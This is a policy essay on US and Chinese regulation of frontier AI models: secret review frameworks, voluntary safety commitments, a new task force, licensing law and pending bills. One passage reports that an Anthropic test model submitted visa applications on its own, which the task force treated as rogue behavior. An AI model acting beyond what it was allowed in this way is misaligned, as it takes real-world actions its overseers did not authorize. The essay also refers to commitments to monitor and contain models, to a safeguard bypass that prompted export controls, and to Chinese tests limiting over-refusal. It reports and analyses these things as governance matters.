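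The agencies finished the voluntary framework around their August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that a White House official had confirmed this without describing the contents. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House showed its AI review framework to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including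 which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The NSA has good reasons to keep part of its hacking test secret. If it published the whole test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. But a medical board can publish what its exam covers, the passing score and how to appeal without publishing the questions. The NSA could do the same with little risk, because none of those facts would help anyone break into a computer.

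The secrecy hurts small developers more than large ones. A large company that has read the framework can plan a launch around the review. A start-up has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and may not know that it should. It may also be unable to tell its investors how long a launch will take. Few start-ups now have models good enough at hacking to be covered. But open-weight models are months behind the frontier on hacking, so a small developer's model could meet the threshold next year unless the NSA raises it.

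Open-weight developers have a further problem. The order assumes a gradual release, but nobody can recall published weights if something goes wrong. A cautious official would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open models, although their developers have had the least say in how strict officials should be.

### Promises with dates

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from getting into computer systems they shouldn't. They also promised outside audits and a committee of independent board members to review progress. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White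 House announced no way to enforce these promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", saying it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

Days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first acted after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, although no published rule set a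 deadline.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other failures.

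On December 3 the task force met the six companies and set dates. The White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, gives two deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put controls on its models in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

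These commitments are more specific than September's, and a journalist can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a new model in February and receive the audit in the summer.

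### Was it a license?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most issues, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Congress passed no law for this purpose, and the rules are secret. The Center says that after the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models, every later request carried an implicit threat. It says an administration could abuse this power by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or by holding back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead.

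The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the controls were necessary for security. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services would misuse the models. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis.

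The two June decisions need separate answers. Anthropic was subject to a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense, since it would have broken the law by serving a foreign customer without a license. The requirement formally applied to exports, so Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans, but in practice nobody could use the models without the government's consent.

No known rule stopped OpenAI from launching as planned, so its preview was not a license. It felt like one because the company could have received a letter that afternoon. This arrangement is odd even for people who want the government to control dangerous models, since a company willing to gamble could ignore the request, while a cautious one would comply even with unjustified requests.

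It is harder to say whether the administration singled out Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, in a contract dispute, and the two sides were fighting in court. Only Anthropic received a letter, which concerned a weakness that the company said other models shared. But the government also held back OpenAI's model, although OpenAI had signed its own contract with the department. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Nobody can clear up such suspicions when the decision is secret, which is bad for the government too if its reasons were good.

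Some critics accept that officials should sometimes be able to block a deployment. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's strongest critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic, the company the June letter affected most, has also said that it supports a transparent statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

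### Whose safety record counted?

Nothing made public about these decisions shows that anyone's record of safe operation counted, for or against them.

| Decision | What it reportedly turned on |
|---|---|
| Which models the June 2 order covers | Hacking ability |
| License requirement for Mythos and Fable | A way around the models' safeguards |
| Early access to Mythos 5 on June 26 | Operating or defending critical infrastructure |
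| End of the controls on June 30 | Anthropic's promises about its future conduct |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | A government request, after officials saw the plans and the model's capabilities |

The criterion for early access to Mythos, like the one for Project Glasswing, favors organizations with the most to protect. Some of them have run power plants or hospitals safely for decades, but officials gave no sign of having compared their records.

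Supporters of earned permission could still build on what happened. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises, so the company's record from July onward matters. Michael's reporting system could produce the same kind of record for every frontier developer. But that system would depend on candid reports, and a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" may not encourage companies to volunteer their near misses.

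### What the courts would ask

An American company can challenge a decision like these on three main grounds: free speech, the power Congress has given the government, and fair procedure.

The free-speech argument is that the government may not require permission to publish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect it to protect text that people write with a model, though the model itself would have no speech rights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so the paper comes from people who would like courts to uphold such controls.

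Courts allow some systems of advance permission, even for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve every film before anyone could show it. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to stop a film, to go to court itself and prove its case. The judge then had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could meet this standard. The June decisions would have trouble meeting it, since the government set no deadline for itself and never had to prove anything to a judge. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption licenses of the 1990s succeeded before an appeals panel on similar grounds.

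A secrecy rule for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publishing a result threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A description of a working attack on a hospital's computers might meet that test, but a paper on a more efficient way to train models probably would not, even if it led to dangerous models sooner.

The argument about power is stronger against what happened in June. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI would need a new law. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies". It is doubtful that this includes remote access to a chatbot. Congress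 has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads this as a sign that the department doesn't have that power yet. The government could reply that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that already exists, and that judges usually defer more to presidents on national security.

Getting to court is also difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people ask a judge whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Because the controls ended within weeks, a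 judge might decide that there is nothing left to rule on, but the government's right to reimpose them is a reason to hear the case.

Anthropic had less reason to sue. A lawsuit could have taken months, while an agreement with the department brought its models back in 18 days. If most companies reason the same way, courts will rarely test the power, and its limits will depend on what each company is willing to accept.

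Fair procedure normally requires the government to tell a license holder what they have done wrong and hear their side before taking the license away. Emergencies are an exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors order the destruction of spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because people might have eaten it in the meantime and the owner could sue afterward. A model that is helping attackers break into hospitals is a reasonable parallel, and would justify switching it off immediately and hearing the company's case the next week. Mark and Scher see little risk from this line of argument as long as the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

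Fairness also conflicts with speed. Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, which can take more than a year. By then the models the rule was written for may be obsolete. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting the procedure in law, including a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal, while letting an agency update the technical threshold quickly.

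### How China approves AI services

China already requires approval before a company can offer most chatbots to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply the requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The process has four steps:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard, or hires a specialist to do it, and writes a security assessment.
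2. It files the assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, together with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office studies the file and tries out the service, then passes the case to the national office.
4. The national office does its own review and adds the service to a public list if it passes.

Chinese law calls this "filing", but it works as an approval of one particular service, because a company can't launch until the regulator accepts the file. A company that builds an app on an already approved model goes through a simpler local procedure.

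The regulator approved the first group of services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, in August 2023. It had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

The technical standard of February 2024 sets exact pass marks. A national standard that took the same general approach replaced it in November 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark in 2024 |
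|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test is clever because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything. An American evaluator checking whether a model helps with biological weapons could likewise require the model to answer ordinary biology questions.

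The problem is what the standard counts as acceptable. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, business misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None of the pass marks measures how well a model can hack, the one thing Executive Order 14409 does measure, so a model could pass every test in the table and still be dangerous in the way Mythos was.

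The Chinese rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's research or in-house use. They do little to stop a developer from publishing weights for people abroad to download. This helps explain how a country with compulsory approval can produce the best open-weight models.

In one respect the Chinese system is fairer to newcomers than the American framework. A start-up can read the standard, test its model against it and estimate its chances, and hundreds of services have passed. But the regulator publishes only its approvals, and a company refused on political grounds has little hope of winning in court. Clear rules also don't make a system fair if they require censorship. The Center for American Progress worries that an American administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. The First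 Amendment would forbid many such demands, but courts can't strike down demands that no one brings before them.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace the improvised arrangement with a law. The FRONTIER Act, which was new when the Center for American Progress mentioned it in August, relies on private examiners and auditors. The bill would at least give every developer of a given size the same published duties. But the June decisions were about particular models, and the power to examine a company's practices is different from the power to block a model. The Center also lists an AI Kill Switch Act among the early attempts to deal with such cases.

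The Congressional Research Service describes two more proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain AI models before deployment. A draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency and assessment, with security tests for frontier models.

A draft in the Senate comes closest to a model license. Its negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reported its terms as they stood in mid-September:

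- Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes.
- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- The bill would override state AI laws.

The proposal would apply only to the most capable models, which Reuters said belonged to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

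The right to go to court would be a large improvement on the situation in June, but its value would depend on details the negotiators had not yet agreed on. If a model stays blocked during the case, a company might win after a year, when its model is out of date. If the company can release the model during the case, a government victory might come too late, especially if the company has published the weights. Congress could keep the model blocked until a judge rules, and require that ruling within, say, 30 days.

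It also matters whether the government must approve every covered model or only has the power to block one. A slow or understaffed agency would delay every developer if approval were required, but it would let dangerous models through if developers could release them unless officials objected. The reported terms describe a power to block, which suggests that developers would not need approval. That would be easier on developers, but the government would have to see each model early enough to object, and the June order only asks companies to allow this.

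The bill's prospects were poor in the autumn. Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the September accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called a consensus "elusive". If Congress overrode the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois and replaced them with only a power to block models, the public could end up knowing less than it does now about models the government had allowed.
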